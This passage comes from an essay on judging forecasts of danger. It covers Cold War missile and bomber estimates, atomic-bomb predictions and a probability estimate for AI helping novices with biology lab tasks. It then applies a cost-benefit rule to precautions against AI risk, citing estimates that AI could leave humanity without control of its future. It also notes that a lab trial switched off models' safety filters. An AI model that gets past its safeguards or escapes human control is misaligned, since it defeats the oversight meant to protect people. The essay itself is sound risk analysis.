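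Military intelligence comes closer to doing this, because analysts have to estimate every part of an opponent's forces, whether or not it worries them. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that American analysts in the 1950s expected too many Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and heavy bombers, but too few medium bombers and, early in the decade, too few ground troops. A list of alarms from that decade would have contained only the overestimates.

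Sometimes people foresee the danger but not the discovery that makes it possible. The chemist Frederick Soddy warned about atomic explosions in 1903, and H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Yet Badash and colleagues found that nobody had anticipated fission, because physicists had only seen atoms lose small pieces. Someone scoring forecasts could count the bomb as predicted 31 years ahead, in Wells's novel, or as a surprise in 1939.

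### Prevented, or never coming?

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Defenders of almost any failed warning can say this, so they need evidence that the danger was already developing and that whoever was causing it changed course because of the response. Prevention is a poor explanation if the danger also did not appear where nobody responded, or after the response ended.

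The American "missile gap" is documented well enough to check the forecasts behind it. Until early 1957, intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be operational in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In December 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but it had four in 1961.

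Garthoff's account suggests that the American response did not prevent the other 496 missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first missile and were waiting for a better one. A long break in testing in 1958 and 1959 had already pointed to technical problems, though the US Air Force took it as a sign that the missile was ready. If American strength had deterred the Soviet Union from building missiles, the Soviet force should have stayed small. Instead it grew to 209 launchers by the mid-1960s and about 1,450 by 1971, the number that the Air Force had forecast as a maximum for 1966. The warning was too early, and the agencies' poor information and worst-case assumptions explain the error better than prevention does.

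Warnings can also help create a danger. Garthoff says that American analysts almost never considered that their estimates, by changing American policy, could affect what the Soviet Union built. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, partly because they feared a German one. Their letter helped start American work on the bomb, although Badash and colleagues think a project would probably have begun anyway and that the scientists had overrated Germany. According to Ord's book, as cited in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme, because the programme's founders reasoned that weapons worth banning must be effective.

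### Which mistake costs more

Intelligence analysts had a reason to lean towards the worst case. They believed that underestimating the Soviet threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to what Garthoff calls "over insurance". From 1955 to 1957 they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

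A forecast can be too high even if the forecaster misjudged nothing. Suppose underestimating by one missile does nine times as much harm as overestimating by one. The estimate that minimizes expected harm then has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true number. An analyst with perfect judgment who reports that estimate will be too high nine times out of ten, which misleads readers who take it for the most likely number. The December 1957 estimate said "up to" 500, but the public argued about a gap that people believed was coming.

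Experts who speak in public may face the opposite pressure. Yudkowsky compares them with students in a 1968 experiment who sat in a room filling with smoke. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. He thinks AI researchers call advanced AI distant because they are afraid of looking foolish. He once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. They had just been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off, but only two answered, both hesitantly. This is an anecdote, and the silence could also have been ordinary caution. Still, forecasters' incentives differ so much that no single correction will suit all of them.

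### An estimate for one AI claim

Ashish Jha's question about whether anyone will succeed in making a biological weapon within five years is too vague to score. A narrower claim about AI and biology would be that, by the end of 2031, at least half of novices using AI will complete all three core tasks in a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial, up from about 5% in the original. This would test usable capability as closely as a trial with harmless materials can.

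No collection of past forecasts matches this claim well, but three are near enough to give a starting rate:

- 20%, from the prominent claims about AI in the AI Forecast Ledger, of which one in five came true
- 45%, from Kahn and Wiener's innovations for the year 2000
- 65%, from Kott and Perconti's average score for weapons, protection and vehicles

Open deadlines make the 20% figure very uncertain, because only five of the ledger's eleven claims had been settled. The rate will be 64% if all six open claims come true and 9% if none does. The deadlines behind the other two figures have passed.

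Selection and incentives could bias the answer in either direction. The ledger's compilers chose famous claims, which probably fail more often than ordinary ones. Kott and Perconti left out biological weapons and used a standard that is easier to meet than usable capability. People who warn about AI may name early dates to get attention, but most scored forecasts of AI skills since 2022 have been too late. To allow for these possible biases, the table shows the odds halved and doubled, though the factor of two is only a modest guess.

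| Starting rate | Odds halved | No change | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 29% | 45% | 62% |
| 65% | 48% | 65% | 79% |

The estimate ranges from 11% to 79%. Changing the comparison set moves it by 45 percentage points, while going from halved to doubled odds moves it by at most 33, so it is more useful to debate which past forecasts are comparable than to refine the corrections.

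The other two distortions hardly affect this number. Prevention matters little because the trial's organisers switched off the models' safety filters, though it would matter a great deal for a forecast of attacks. Dangers that nobody warned about don't change the chance that this claim is right, but they raise the chance that AI causes some other harm.

Evidence from the trial supports the lower part of the table. Most participants who had made the right choices beforehand still failed at a single core task, so better advice alone would probably not get half of all novices through three. But models have improved a great deal and have five more years to improve. About one in four seems a reasonable estimate, though it would be hard to show that 10% or 50% was wrong.

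### Acting without a date

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI more intelligent than humans would be lethal and that nobody knows when it will come, so governments must be able to act without waiting for a date. Szilard could not have told Roosevelt in 1939 that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023.

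Forecasters predict dates poorly, but with some skill. About a third of the long-range forecasts in Mullins's collection came within 30% of their horizon, and forecasters predicted some AI benchmark scores closely a year ahead. Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on the decision being made.

Rabi had a simple way to think about such decisions. He told Fermi that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Written as a rule, this means acting if the probability p of the danger, multiplied by the loss L that the precaution would avert, is greater than its cost C:

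p × L > C

The precaution is therefore worthwhile if p is greater than C/L. Suppose that the capability in the AI claim, if it arrived, would bring a 2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Suppose also that a precaution would remove a tenth of that risk. Then L is 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. These figures are invented, but they show when the wide range of estimates matters:

| Cost of the precaution | Probability needed | Decision for estimates from 11% to 79% |
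|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | Act |
| $1 billion | 50% | Depends on the estimate |
| $5 billion | Over 100% | Don't act |

People who disagree completely about the forecast should still agree on whether to take the cheapest precaution and whether to take the most expensive one. A better forecast would be valuable only for deciding on the one in the middle.

The case against a precaution has to include harms that are easy to overlook. *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), a critical review of Ord's book by the Washington Legal Foundation, an American free-market legal group, points out that people notice deaths from a drug that regulators approved more readily than deaths from the lack of a drug that they delayed. The harm from safety rules that slow down medical research is also easy to overlook. The rule may still favour the precaution once all these harms are included.

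Dates matter again when a precaution has a yearly cost. At $100 million a year, protection against something that arrives in five years costs $500 million, well below the $2 billion loss it would avert. If the danger takes forty years, the protection costs $4 billion and is no longer worth it, at least if we value future money the same as present money. Measures that take a long time to prepare may come too late if we wait for a date. Yudkowsky borrows Stuart Russell's example that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start planning today. The case for acting without a date is therefore good for measures that are cheap or slow to prepare, but weak for expensive measures that could start later.

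Human extinction is harder to fit into the rule, because a large enough loss would seem to justify almost any cost at any probability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects that conclusion and says that a sufficiently remote possibility is not worth thinking about. Ord's estimate is far from remote. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity will arrive this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which makes 10%. Halving the chance of arrival would still leave 5%. The difference between 5% and 10% would rarely change the decision when the loss is that large, so a sceptic would do better to challenge the 20%, which no record of past arrival dates can test.
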